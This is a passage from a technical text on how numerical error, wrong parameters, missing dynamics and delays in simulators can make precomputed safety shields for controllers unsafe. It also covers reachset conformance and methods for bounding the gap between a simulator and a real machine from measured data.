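The simplest check on integration error is to repeat the runs with half the step and compare where they end. The error of Euler's method is roughly proportional to $h$, so halving the step halves the error, and the difference between the two results is about as large as the error that remains. For the falling ball, the results for steps of 0.01 and 0.005 s differ by 0.00245 m, which is exactly the remaining error. For a method whose error shrinks with $h^q$, the estimate is

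$$\text{remaining error} \approx \frac{|\,x_{h/2} - x_h\,|}{2^q - 1}.$$

The error affects this particular game only if it changes the successor cells. In the table above, the cells change between steps of 0.02 and 0.01 s but not between 0.01 and 0.005 s. The end states are worth comparing too, because they show how close the error comes to changing a cell.

A second pass with half the step takes about twice as long as the first, so the check roughly triples the total computing time. A shield that takes 19 minutes would then take about an hour. Checking only the cells along the edge of the winning region would be faster, but it can miss errors that put the edge in the wrong place.

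The two runs can agree and still both be wrong. They may miss the same short bounce, and near events the error often does not shrink in proportion to the step length. Comparing the runs also cannot reveal a coding mistake that has the same effect at every step length.

### Computing a set instead of a point

*Validated integration* proves a bound on the numerical error, which step-halving only estimates. It returns an *enclosure*, a set guaranteed to contain the exact solution, instead of a single end state. The game then gets an arrow to every cell that the enclosure touches. If the enclosure contains the solutions from every starting state in a cell, this also removes the sampling error. JuliaReach works this way, and for the ball it took about 130 times as long as sampling.

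The *set-based Euler method*, which Kim Larsen and others developed for the game solver UPPAAL TIGA, builds its enclosures from ordinary Euler steps. Goorden, Larsen and colleagues, in *Guaranteed safe controller synthesis for switched systems using analytical solutions*, restate its main theorem. Take all starting states within a distance $r$ of a point $\tilde{x}_0$, and let $f$ be the rate of change under the chosen action. Every exact solution from these states then satisfies

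$$\big\|\,x(t) - \big(\tilde{x}_0 + t f(\tilde{x}_0)\big)\big\| \le \delta(r,t)$$

throughout the control period. A ball-shaped set around the Euler solution thus contains every possible state, including those between decisions, which sampled shields ignore.

The radius $\delta$ depends on three constants of the system. One of them, the *one-sided Lipschitz constant* $\lambda$, limits how fast two solutions can move apart:

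$$\langle f(x) - f(y),\, x - y\rangle \le \lambda \|x - y\|^2.$$

*Euler's method applied to the control of switched systems* uses this constant, $\lambda$, to estimate the error of an Euler step. Over a time $t$, the distance between two solutions grows by a factor of at most $e^{\lambda t}$. For free flight, $\lambda = 0.5$, so the initial radius grows by at most about 5% in a tenth of a second. The method then adds the error of the Euler step itself.

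The bounds can become too loose to use. In a cruise control example with a control period of one second, Goorden and colleagues found that five Euler steps per period gave much looser bounds than the exact solution, and about sixty were needed to come close. For a stormwater pond, the bounds grew so quickly that the program could not store them. Goorden and colleagues suspect that the shape of the enclosure is part of the cause. A ball has the same radius in every variable, so uncertainty about the water level spreads to the rain intensity, even on a dry day when that intensity is exactly zero.

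Their alternative replaces the Euler steps with an exact formula for the motion and bounds each variable separately. This requires a system that has such a formula and in which larger starting values always lead to larger later values. With these bounds, they computed a safe controller for the pond for the next five hours on a laptop in two minutes, using 4.6 GB of memory, but 200 GB was not enough for six hours.

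Exact formulas also need checking. In the cruise control example, the equation for the distance subtracts one car's speed from the other's, but the printed solution adds them. A program that used this solution would calculate that the distance between two cars both driving at 20 m/s grows by 40 m in a second. This is probably a misprint, since the formula for the smallest distance has the correct sign and the simulated bounds fit the real distance.

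Neither method covers the bouncing ball, because both assume that the environment changes its behaviour only at fixed times, but the ball can bounce at any moment. Goorden and colleagues leave that case to future work.

When validated integration succeeds, its error bound can be included in a margin in the game. But the method needs the equations, so it can't be used on a black-box simulator. In that case the engineer can only vary the step size, if the program allows it. In some physics engines, the contact rules exist only as code, so there are no separate equations to compare them with, and only measurements on the plant can show how wrong the simulator is.

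It helps to deal with the numerical error before taking such measurements, because a badly chosen step can distort the parameters fitted to them. With Euler's method and a step of 0.01 s, a ball released from rest falls 4.4 cm in the first tenth of a second instead of 4.9 cm. An engineer who adjusted gravity to match the measured fall would get 10.9 m/s², which reproduces this distance correctly only with the same step.

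## Wrong parameters and missing dynamics

A simulator that solves its equations perfectly still produces a bad shield if the equations do not describe the plant. Write the model's parameters, such as the rebound factor of a ball or the mass of a car, as a list $\theta$. If the equations have the right form but the wrong numbers, some other setting $\theta^*$ would make them match the plant:

$$f_{\text{plant}}(s,a) = f_{\text{model}}(s,a;\theta^*) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

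If the model lacks part of the dynamics, no parameter setting makes it match the real system. For example, a real ball may react late to a hit, and changing the model's rebound factor cannot reproduce that delay. An engineer can look for the effect of a wrong parameter by trying other values in the simulator, but none of those trials will include the missing mechanism.

### A rebound factor that is slightly too high

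An idealised version of the ball game shows how much a small parameter error can matter. Suppose the player always hits the ball exactly as it rises through 4 m, every hit is the weakest possible, and every rebound has the same factor $\beta$. No other moment is better, because the ball can't be hit below 4 m and, at speeds up to about 19 m/s, a hit adds more energy the faster the ball is rising. A real player can act only every 0.1 s, so it usually hits a little later and does slightly worse.

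Let $H$ be the peak the ball would reach if left alone. It passes 4 m at $v = \sqrt{2g(H-4)}$, with $g = 9.81$, and the hit sends it down at $0.9v+4$. It then reaches the ground with the energy of a ball dropped from a height of $4 + (0.9v+4)^2/2g$. The rebound keeps a share $\beta^2$ of that energy, so the next peak is

$$H' = \beta^2\left(4 + \frac{(0.9v+4)^2}{2g}\right).$$

Setting $H' = H$ gives the peaks at which the hit exactly replaces the energy lost in the bounce. For $\beta = 0.85$, the lowest value in the model, these are 4.30 m and 9.20 m. Between these two heights, each peak is higher than the last. Above 9.20 m, the peaks fall towards 9.20 m but never below it. The player can therefore keep the ball in play from any peak above 4.30 m. Below 4.30 m, each peak is lower than the last until the ball no longer reaches 4 m.

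| Rebound factor | Lowest peak from which the player can keep the ball in play | Lowest peak from which the player can first let it bounce once without a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 4.18 m | 5.65 m |
| 0.85 | 4.30 m | 5.96 m |
| 0.84 | 4.51 m | 6.40 m |
| 0.83 | 5.04 m | 7.32 m |
| 0.82 | none | none |

Lowering the factor from 0.85 to 0.84 raises the limit by 21 cm, and lowering it to 0.83 raises the limit by another 53 cm. Below about 0.828, the player cannot keep the ball in play from any height. The winning region therefore shrinks faster as the error grows, and a change of less than 3% in this one parameter eliminates it.

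Suppose the shield assumes a factor of 0.85 but the real factor is 0.83. From a peak of 4.5 m, the model predicts that the ball will rise to 4.60 m after the next hit. The real ball reaches 4.39 m, then 4.23 m, then 3.99 m, at which point the player has lost it. These figures assume that every hit has the lowest strength. With medium-strength hits, the player would lose the ball after five hits instead of three. Hitting was the best available action each time, so the mistake was an earlier decision, permitted by the shield, that let the ball sink to 4.5 m.

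That decision can come much earlier. For example, when a ball is released at 7 m, the lowest starting height in the model, the shield permits the player not to hit it, because the model's ball returns to at least 5.06 m. The real ball returns to 4.82 m, just below the limit for 0.83. A hit at the moment of release would have brought it back to 5.38 m and kept it in play. Without that hit, and with only the weakest hits afterwards, the peaks fall to 4.79, 4.76 and 4.71 m, and keep falling until the tenth hit leaves the ball at 3.53 m, about 13 seconds and more than a hundred decisions after the release. The peaks after the first seven hits are still inside the model's winning region, so the table still lists a permitted action for each of them.

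Stronger hits could save this ball. With hits of medium strength, the limit for 0.83 is 4.58 m, so a ball at 4.82 m recovers. A plant with this fault would therefore lose some balls and keep others after the same decision, which makes the cause harder to trace.

A learning controller often makes such decisions because it loses a point for every hit. In the idealised game, letting a ball bounce from a peak between 5.96 and 6.98 m returns the model's ball to between 4.30 and 5.04 m, from which the player can stay safe at 0.85 but not at 0.83. The strategy that Brorholt and colleagues trained under Coshy's shield made 34.6 hits in 120 seconds on average, or one every 3.5 seconds. Hitting the ball at every rise through 4 m would take about one hit a second, so the trained strategy evidently lets many bounces pass.

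*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that, in experiments, controllers trained under a shield caused more safety violations than conventionally trained ones once the shield was removed. They had probably never needed to learn to avoid unsafe actions. A shield with a wrong parameter may cause a similar problem even while in place, because it fails to block some of the actions that such a controller relies on it to block.

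### Experiments that change the plant and keep the filter

The closest published test of this kind concerns a car. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to do roughly what a winning region does. The network gives each state a value that is meant to be positive if the car can still stay on the track despite the worst modelled disturbance. A filter then replaces any command that would reduce this value too quickly.

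One version of the filter assumed a friction coefficient of 0.92 between tyres and road, the value identified for the test car. Sahin and colleagues simulated it on surfaces with other coefficients, 30 times on each. The underlying controller was deliberately bad and, without a filter, left the track in every run.

| True friction coefficient | Runs in which the car left the track |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% |
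| 0.6 | 100% |
| 0.92 (as assumed) | 0% |
| 1.2 | 33% |
| 1.6 | 57% |
| 2.0 | 53% |

A second experiment tested a filter that takes the friction coefficient as an input, using 81 combinations of assumed and true values. Errors of up to about 0.10 caused no violations. With a true value of 0.92, an error of 0.20 led to violations in 40% of runs if the assumed value was too low and 43% if it was too high. An error of 0.30 in either direction led to violations in roughly 90% of runs. Thirty runs without a violation are weak evidence that the smaller errors are harmless, because by the zero-failure formula they are compatible with a violation probability of up to 16%.

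Surprisingly, the car's filter also failed when it assumed too little grip. A car with more grip than assumed probably turns more sharply than the filter's model predicts, so a correction sized for a slippery road can itself take the car off the track. By contrast, assuming too weak a rebound is harmless for keeping the ball in play, because extra energy only helps. A single pessimistic value therefore doesn't replace a margin, which allows for a range of values that contains the true one. On slippery surfaces, overestimating grip was still the worse mistake. At a true value of 0.72, assuming 0.92 led to violations in 73% of runs, while assuming 0.52 led to violations in 17%.

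Sahin and colleagues also drove a full-size car on a surface with an identified friction coefficient of 0.92, with the filter set to values from 0.80 to 1.00. The car stayed inside its corridor every time, even when a professional driver tried to leave it. In simulation with the same friction, the first failures appeared at settings of 0.72 and 1.12, which they did not try on the car.

These percentages are for one learned filter and do not apply to a table computed by Coshy. There appears to be no published experiment that changes the plant's parameters while keeping fixed a shield computed on a grid from simulator samples.

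Other studies do change the dynamics, but they also let the shield adapt. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) varied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction for simulated robots without giving the controller the values. Their shield infers the current dynamics from recent movements, and it reduced violations compared with other methods, even for parameter values outside the training range. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield updated from a learned model allowed about as many violations in most environments as one computed from the true model. Both results are encouraging for adaptive shields, but neither study measures how wrong the parameters can be before a fixed shield fails.

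### Dynamics that the model lacks

A safety filter built on incomplete equations can be worse than no filter. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, 2026) tests filters on a simulated small racing car with tyres that lose grip, steering that takes time to turn and a motor that lags. One filter used a kinematic model, which describes the car's motion by its geometry and leaves out all three effects. Without a filter, the car crashed or left the track in 1 of 200 runs at 3.5 m/s and in 12 of 200 at 4 m/s. With the kinematic filter, the counts were 58 and 70.

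Vamsi and colleagues blame the missing dynamics. Their own filter, which used a model learned from the simulated car, had no unsafe runs at either speed with the same planner. But the two filters differ in more than their equations, and the researchers did not run the kinematic filter's method with the full dynamics, so the missing dynamics may explain only part of the difference.

The safety game assumes that the player sees the current state and that the action starts at once, but real sensors and actuators have delays. In the idealised ball game, suppose each hit lands one control period (0.1 s) late and the rebound factor is 0.85, as modelled. By then the ball is higher but slower, so the hit adds less energy. After a peak of 4.5 m, the next peaks are 4.38, 4.19 and 3.87 m, and the player can then no longer keep the ball in play. The lowest peak from which the player can keep the ball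 in play rises from 4.30 to 4.86 m. With a delay of two periods, the player cannot keep the ball in play from any peak. A controller that took the delay into account could send the command early, but a shield computed without the delay does not require it to.

Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, include the delay in the game used to compute the shield. If information arrives up to $\delta$ steps late, the shield stores the last $\delta$ actions and permits only next actions that are safe in every state the system may have reached since the last observation. When a car approaches a pedestrian who can walk 1 m per half-second step, the shield must account for every position the pedestrian could have reached in that time, so the car brakes earlier.

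Protecting against delay makes the shield more restrictive and harder to compute. In a grid world where a robot collects treasures and must avoid a child, a delay of three steps cut the robot's average score from 42.5 to 26.8. Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with three steps of delay.

The driving experiments by Cano Córdoba and colleagues are also a rare case of a shield computed from one model and run on a more detailed one. They computed the shield from a game that modeled each car with simple equations, which overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking, and tested it in the driving simulator CARLA. The shielded car never violated the safety property, but in the pedestrian scenario it sometimes reached states where the shield permitted no action. The researchers attribute this to the coarse discretization.

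The real system's behaviour may depend on state that the shield doesn't measure. Suppose the ball is made of rubber and its rebound factor is 0.83 when cold and 0.87 when warm. The shield's table is indexed only by height and velocity, so one entry covers both behaviours. If $z$ is the temperature, the plant's successor is $f_{\text{plant}}(s,z,a)$, and the gap $e(s,a)$ no longer has a single value. An engineer who measured only warm balls would set the model's lower limit on the rebound factor too high.

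Such variation does not average out like noise, because a cold ball, like the worn one discussed earlier, rebounds weakly bounce after bounce. Wear is even more persistent, and it can make a shield unsafe months after it passed every test. Sahin and colleagues' filter does not cover tyre overheating or wear, and they drove only on dry pavement.

*Noise wider than modelled.* The exact game covers any sequence of rebounds within the modelled range, but a single rebound outside that range may be enough to lose the ball. From a peak of 4.5 m, one rebound with a factor of 0.82 brings the ball to 4.28 m, just below the limit of 4.30 m. Even if every later rebound has a factor of at least 0.85, the ball may be lost five hits later.

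Measurements are noisy too, but Theorem 1 assumes the controller finds the right cell. Coshy's grid for the ball has velocity intervals of 0.02 m/s, so a sensor error of 0.05 m/s shifts the lookup by two or three cells. Near the edge of the winning region, the table may then permit an action that it forbids in the ball's actual cell.

A shield's model may leave out events that can happen on the real system. The shield for Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank permits opening the inlet valve at 93 litres because the valve is supposed to close after three seconds. If the valve sticks and stays open for five, the level can reach 103 litres in a tank that holds 100, even with the inflow inside its modelled range. The model has no state in which the valve is stuck, so the adversary in the game can never make it stick.

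### Errors that come from Coshy's settings

Some dynamics in the model are lost from the shield computation because Coshy starts each simulation with the variables outside the grid at their initial values. Brorholt and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a variable can be left out of the grid if it always has the same value when the controller acts, or if it only records performance. In the ball game, the clock can be left out because it is always zero when the player chooses, and the hit counter can be left out because it only records performance.

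Their oil pump example shows how an omission could make a shield unsafe. The pump feeds a tank from which a machine draws oil in a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds, and once switched off, the pump must stay off for two seconds. Suppose a user left the position within the 20-second pattern out of the grid to save cells. Each simulation would then start at the beginning of the pattern, whatever point the machine had actually reached. If the machine draws little oil at the beginning, the shield would allow the pump to be switched off when the oil level is too low for the busiest part of the pattern.

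The same applies to the DC-DC converter, whose published shield is shown for an output resistance of 30 ohms. A shield computed on a grid that omits the resistance would apply only to its initial value. If the resistance changed during operation, the table would still list the actions that are safe for the initial value.

A model can safely leave out timing variation only if the real system makes decisions at regular intervals. Brorholt and colleagues changed the ball model so that the interval between decisions varied at random between 0.05 and 0.1 s, and Coshy produced a slightly different shield. Neither model covers a busy controller that sometimes takes 0.15 s.

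Counting all states outside the grid as safe can introduce a different error. Doing so is reasonable for the ball, because a ball that leaves the grid by falling faster than 13 m/s rebounds to at least 6.2 m. But if the grid for a water tank runs from 0 to 100 litres, an overflow takes the level out of the grid. The game would count the overflow as safe, and the shield would permit opening the valve on a nearly full tank.

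The automatic option can err in the opposite direction. It samples states beyond the grid and treats everything outside the grid as unsafe if any sample is unsafe. For the ball, the samples include an impossible state: a stopped ball at a height of 22 m with a velocity of 26 m/s. The resulting shield forbids some harmless hits.

Unlike a wrong rebound factor, these faults can show up in ordinary simulated runs, because the model itself is still complete. A run of the oil pump passes through the whole consumption pattern even if the grid leaves it out, and a run of the tank records an overflow even if the game counted it as safe. The runs must use the full model and reach the critical states, so they need a controller whose objective leads it there.

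### What varying the parameters can reveal

A *parameter sweep* repeats the test runs with the same shield but different simulator parameters. For the ball, the engineer would compute the shield once with the usual range and then run it with rebound factors of 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 and so on. The violations would show how far the factor can drop before the shield fails. Small steps seem advisable because, in the table of limits above, the whole winning region disappears between 0.83 and 0.82.

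The runs also have to be long enough. With a factor of 0.82 and the weakest hits, only the 25th hit leaves a ball that starts from a peak of 9 m below 4 m, so a ten-second test could miss the problem. Here too, a controller trained to use few hits is a better test than a random one.

The sweep tests only systems in the family $f_{\text{model}}(s,a;\theta)$, however many values it includes. If the plant belongs to that family, a wide and fine enough sweep comes close to its behaviour. But if the plant has a delay that the model lacks, every simulated ball still responds to a hit at once, so finding no violations doesn't show whether the shield is safe when hits are delayed.

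*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) gives an example of such a family. A train's real acceleration is $a = \theta u + \varphi$, where $u$ is the commanded acceleration and $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. Different values can represent weak brakes or a constant slope, but no pair of values represents brakes that respond half a second late. In *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025), the unknowns are the mass of a box and its friction against a robot's grippers. A box whose contents slide during the lift is outside that family, even if its mass and friction are in the middle of their ranges.

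An engineer who suspects a delay can add it to the model as a new parameter and include it in the sweep. This turns missing dynamics into an uncertain parameter, but only for mechanisms that someone has thought of. To find the others, the engineer has to compare the model with measurements from the plant.

A sweep may also cover a missing effect by luck. In the idealised game, a shield computed for a factor of 0.83 keeps the ball above 5.04 m, which is also high enough for a ball with a factor of 0.85 that is always hit one period late. The shield would not be enough if the hits came two periods late, and the sweep's results would be the same in both cases.

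## Measuring the gap from plant data

To measure the gap $e(s,a)$ for one state and action, an engineer records the plant's next state and compares it with the simulator's next state for the same state and action. A shield needs a bound on the gap for every state and action that may occur, but nobody can record them all. Published methods differ mainly in how they use the recorded cases to bound the gap in the others.

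### Reachset conformance

A model *conforms* to a plant if it allows everything that the plant can do. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, define one version of this relation, *reachset conformance*, by means of test cases. A test case $m$ fixes a starting state and a sequence of inputs. The reachable set $\mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}$ contains every measurable output that a system can produce at time step $k$ of that test under any of its disturbances. The model is reachset conformant if

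$$\mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(\text{plant}) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(\text{model}) \quad \text{for all time steps } k \text{ and all possible test cases } m.$$

If the model's reachable set contains the plant's and includes no unsafe output, the plant cannot produce an unsafe output either. This containment is also necessary for every safety rule to transfer from the model to the plant. If the plant can produce an output that the model cannot, the rule "never produce this output" holds in the model but fails on the plant.

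Stricter relations transfer more properties. *Trace conformance* requires the model to reproduce each output sequence of the plant as a whole. A *simulation relation* compares the two systems state by state and also transfers more complex rules about the order of events. Lützow and Althoff prefer the weaker relation because it works with simpler models and less added uncertainty.

A shield can fail even when the weaker relation holds, because shields react to what happened in the previous step. Suppose the level in a tank may be high or low after one period. In the next period, a high level becomes low and a low level becomes high in the model, but neither changes on the plant. For any fixed sequence of valve commands, both systems have the same possible levels at each step, so the model passes every test that begins before the first step. But if a shield permits opening the valve at a high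 level because the model predicts a fall, the real tank overflows.

Tests that start at a high level would reveal the difference. For a shield, the tests should therefore last one control period and cover every starting state:

$$f_{\text{plant}}(s,a) \in R_a(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ in the grid and every action } a,$$

where $R_a(s)$ is the set of possible successors in the model. If the plant is random, every successor it can produce has to lie in this set. Each move of the plant then has an arrow in the exact game, and the proof of Theorem 1 works for the plant as it does for the model.

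### Adding uncertainty until the model encloses the data

A first model rarely conforms, so the engineer adds uncertainty to it. For example, if the model predicts that a ball hitting the ground at 10 m/s leaves at 8.5 to 9.7 m/s, but a real ball leaves at 8.3 m/s, the engineer can lower the smallest rebound factor from 0.85 to 0.83 to include this measurement.

Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, automated the procedure for linear models with two sources of uncertainty:

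$$\dot{x} \in Ax + Bu \oplus \mathcal{W}, \qquad y \in Cx + Du \oplus \mathcal{V}.$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ the input and $y$ the measured output. The set $\mathcal{W}$ contains the possible disturbances of the motion, $\mathcal{V}$ contains the possible measurement errors, and $\oplus$ means that any element of the set may be added. The program looks for the smallest reachable sets $\mathcal{R}^{(m)}(t)$ that still contain every measurement $y_m(t)$:

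$$\min \sum_m \int \big\|\mathcal{R}^{(m)}(t)\big\|\,dt \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_m(t) \in \mathcal{R}^{(m)}(t) \ \text{ for all recorded } m \text{ and } t.$$

In a linear system, the disturbances have the same effect whatever the inputs are. The program can therefore subtract the undisturbed prediction from each measurement, pool the remainders from all tests, and find the sizes of $\mathcal{W}$ and $\mathcal{V}$ by linear programming, which quickly finds the best solution. If the equations contain unknown parameters, the program must also search over their values and repeat this step for each one it tries, which is slower.

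The condition covers only recorded tests, but the definition of conformance requires all possible ones, including a test in which the ball leaves the ground at 8.2 m/s. A single measurement outside the reachable set refutes conformance, but no finite number of measurements inside it can prove conformance, as Lützow and Althoff acknowledge.

Liu and colleagues recorded 33 minutes and 20 seconds of random movements of a six-joint industrial arm. They treated each sampling instant as the start of a new test, which gave them 497,880 test cases per joint. They then fitted six models that differed in whether they included the communication delay and the filter that estimates velocity. Each model enclosed the whole recording once it had enough uncertainty. For the first joint, the most detailed model's reachable sets were about a fifteenth the size of the simplest model's.

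Next, they used an optimizer to find the controller with the smallest tracking error in each model. For the models without delay, it chose gains so high that the real robot became unstable. For the first joint, the simplest model led to a position gain about 27 times as high as the most detailed model did. The models without delay had agreed with the original half hour of data, but that data came from a controller with moderate, hand-tuned gains, so it contained no such instability.

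Liu and colleagues give two reasons: reachset conformance does not transfer stability, and the tests had not excited the dynamics that mattered. They propose a loop: fit the model, compute a controller, run it on the robot, add the new data, and repeat until a run produces no measurement outside the model. When the model included both delay and filter, the loop ended after one round. A shield needs the same loop, because a learner trained under it will explore states that earlier controllers rarely visited. When the loop ends, we know only that the last run stayed inside the model, and each earlier round runs the plant under a controller computed from a model that may be wrong.

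The bound also depends on how engineers estimate the state. Liu and colleagues computed starting velocities with a filter that also uses later measurements, which made the fitted disturbances smaller. A controller doesn't have those later measurements when it looks up a cell. Data for a shield should therefore contain the same estimates that the shield will use, so that the gap includes the estimation error.

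### Where to add the uncertainty

Many different additions can enclose the same data, and some predict new data better than others. For the ball that hits the ground at 10 m/s and leaves at 8.3 m/s, an engineer could either widen the rebound factor or allow an extra error of 0.2 m/s in the velocity after a bounce. Both changes give the same lower limit at 10 m/s. At 14 m/s, a ball with a factor of 0.83 leaves at 11.62 m/s, which the widened factor allows but the fixed error, with its lower limit of 11.7 m/s, does not.

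Lützow and Althoff measured this effect on four simulated systems whose true equations and disturbances they knew. When the program was given the way the uncertainty entered the equations, its reachable sets were as small as those of the true system. When it could only add an error to the output, the sets were 1.88 times as large on average, and some of the fitted models failed to enclose new test runs.

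Knowing less about the equations made the sets even larger. A program that had to find the equations from data alone produced sets 6.5 times the true size. A simpler program of this kind failed to find a usable model in 30% of attempts. A black-box simulator can supply the predictions, so its user does not have to find the equations from data, but may be unable to add uncertainty inside the simulator, where it would fit best.

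Lützow and Althoff add that if an engineer checks the measurements against reachable sets larger than the exact ones, the software for the later safety analysis has to use sets at least as large. The same applies to a shield. If the shield's game takes its transitions from a few sample points, measurements that fit inside a larger enclosure are little evidence that the game covers them. The direct check is to find each recorded step's starting cell, action and ending cell, and see whether the sampled game contains that transition.

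### Conformance for machines that make contact

A bounce switches the motion from one set of equations to another, so the linear method does not apply to it directly. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) extends the method to such *hybrid* systems. Its model has one mode for free motion and one for contact. Each mode has its own linear equations, disturbances and measurement errors, and each transition between modes can add an error to the state. For the ball, the transition error would cover the spread of the rebound velocity.

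The program splits each recording at the moments when the undisturbed model changes mode. It then fits the uncertainty for each mode separately, which keeps the problem small enough for linear programming. An outer loop adjusts the parameters, such as stiffness and surface height.

Tang and Althoff tested the method on two small robots that press a tool onto a wooden board. Each robot hit the board five times at each of seven speeds from 0.1 to 0.25 m/s, and sensors recorded position and force a thousand times a second. The robots normally work at up to 0.2 m/s. Faster impacts can produce forces above 300 newtons and damage the robots.

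A model fitted to ten runs of the first robot, five at 0.1 m/s and five at 0.2 m/s, enclosed every measurement from runs at three speeds in between, although the program had not used these intermediate runs. The model failed at 0.25 m/s because the larger force tilted the robot's mounting. The equations do not include this effect, and it was not visible in the slower runs.

Adding one run at 0.25 m/s to the data was enough for the model to enclose the measurements at 0.25 and 0.225 m/s, but it also made the model wider. The half-width of the force error the model allows during contact rose from about 154 to 240 newtons, which is large relative to the safety limit of 300 newtons.

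The second robot was longer and behaved very differently. With one of its runs added to the first robot's ten, the model enclosed all measurements from both robots except during a 0.05-second stretch, when the second robot's position lay outside by less than 0.2 mm. This is encouraging for a factory with several similar machines, but even a small exception means the model did not conform. A shield computed for one machine needs some data from every other machine that will use it.

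The experiment supports interpolation between tested speeds much better than extrapolation beyond them. But it supports interpolation only for one kind of movement on one board, and interpolation could still fail if an effect such as resonance occurred only in a narrow range of speeds.

### A bound with a stated probability

None of these results says how likely the next measurement is to fall outside the model. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, obtain such a probability by drawing the tests at random. Let $\pi$ be the distribution from which they draw independent pairs of state and action. They measure the gap for $N$ pairs and take the largest value, $\Lambda_N$, as the bound. Their Theorem 2 states that

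$$\Pr\Big[\,\Pr_{\pi}\big(\|e(s,a)\| \le \Lambda_N\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon\,\Big] \ \ge\ 1-(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

The inner probability is over the next pair drawn from $\pi$, and the outer one, the *confidence*, is over the $N$ draws already made. The formula comes from the same calculation as the zero-failure bound on simulated runs, except that a gap above $\Lambda_N$ counts as the failure.

At 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is about $3/N$. This holds for any form of the equations or the noise, but only if the draws are independent, so the 497,880 overlapping test cases from the arm would not qualify.

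Akella and colleagues applied the method to the Robotarium, a laboratory with small wheeled robots, and to a four-legged walking robot. They modeled both kinds of robot as a point that drives forward and turns. To draw a sample, they sent the robot to a random place, recorded its state there and gave it a random command. They then compared the robot with the model over one time step, which was 0.033 seconds for the wheeled robots and 0.1 seconds for the walking robot.

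| Robot | Samples used | Share of gaps below the bound, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled | 600 | at least 99.5% |
| Four-legged | 100 | at least 97% |

The bound for the wheeled robot was 0.198. A set of 2,400 measurements, which included the first 600, agreed with the stated share. Akella and colleagues then developed controllers in a simulator that added random errors up to the bound. On hardware, these controllers avoided all obstacles and reached their goals in 40 randomized tests of the wheeled robot and ten of the walking robot.

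If 99.5% of the ball's steps stayed within the bound, a 120-second run of 1,200 decisions would still contain about six steps outside it, and the theorem does not limit how far they exceed it. To keep the chance of any such step in a run below 1%, about 99.9992% of steps would have to stay within the bound. Showing this at 95% confidence takes roughly 360,000 independent samples. For the ball, that would be ten hours of recording if successive 0.1-second periods were independent, which they are not.

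The bound also depends on $\pi$. Akella and colleagues drew places and commands uniformly, and each sample began after the robot had arrived at a chosen point. A controller in use visits some states far more often than others and may give a command while the robot is moving fast, and the theorem doesn't cover either difference.

A single number for the whole system suits a robot that rolls across a floor better than one that bounces. Suppose a ball is falling at 10 m/s, and at the end of a period the simulated ball is 1 mm above the ground while the real one has just bounced and is rising at 9 m/s. Their velocities differ by 19 m/s, though they land only a fraction of a millisecond apart. One such sample would make $\Lambda_N$ useless for the rest of the flight. In the model by Tang and Althoff, by contrast, an error in the contact mode does not widen the disturbances allowed in free motion.

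### Gap functions and Lipschitz constants

A bound that varies with the state and action avoids paying everywhere for the worst place. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, compute a *simulation-gap function* $\gamma_i(x,u)$ for each state variable $i$, which limits the difference between a simple mathematical model $f$ and a more detailed system $\hat{f}$:

$$|\hat{f}_i(x,u) - f_i(x,u)| \le \gamma_i(x,u) \quad \text{for all states } x \text{ and inputs } u.$$

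The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose sample states so that every state in the region lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. (This $\varepsilon$ is a distance, not a probability.)
2. Run both systems for one time step from each sample state under each of the finitely many inputs.
3. Fit a function $g_i(x,u)$, such as a polynomial, that is at least as large as the measured difference at every sample and has the lowest possible maximum.
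4. Add $L_i\varepsilon$ to cover the states between the samples.

The number $L_i$ is the sum of two *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast a function can change with the state. One is for the difference between the systems and the other for the fitted function. At a state between the samples, the difference may be larger than at the nearest sample and the fitted function may be smaller, but the two changes together amount to at most $L_i\varepsilon$. The result is

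$$\gamma_i(x,u) = g_i(x,u) + L_i\varepsilon.$$

Sangeerth and colleagues claim "100% correctness guarantees" for their bound, in contrast to the probabilistic bound by Akella and colleagues. Their theorem supports a bound that always holds if the Lipschitz constants are correct. However, they estimate these constants from a finite set of runs, and a steep change between the samples would make the estimate too low.

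Contact can make the gap change so abruptly that it has no Lipschitz constant. Suppose the real player can reach the ball at 3.95 m, while the model requires 4 m. If the ball is at 3.97 m and rising at 2 m/s, the real player hits it, but in the model it keeps rising, so the velocities after one period differ by nearly 8 m/s. At 3.94 m they don't differ. If no sample falls in this 5 cm band, neither the fitted function nor the estimated constant will reflect the jump.

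The first test system was a pendulum near its resting position, with 25 possible torques. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.0110 to 0.0022 lowered the largest velocity gap from 0.203 to 0.056 rad/s. The printed formulas for the gap are looser than necessary because they contain an error term that matches $\varepsilon = 0.0056$ instead of the stated 0.0022. The detailed pendulum left its safe range under a controller designed without the gap function and stayed inside under one designed with it, but the two runs started from different states. Sangeerth and colleagues explain that both controllers would have kept the pendulum in range if started from a state in both safe regions. The gap function helped by excluding starting states that were wrongly considered safe based on the simple model.

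In the second test, a wheeled robot called Turtlebot hit an obstacle using the controller designed without the gap function, but reached its target using the one designed with it.

### A simulator in place of the plant

Both detailed systems in these tests were simulators: PyBullet for the pendulum and Gazebo for the Turtlebot. The gap to a real machine therefore has two parts,

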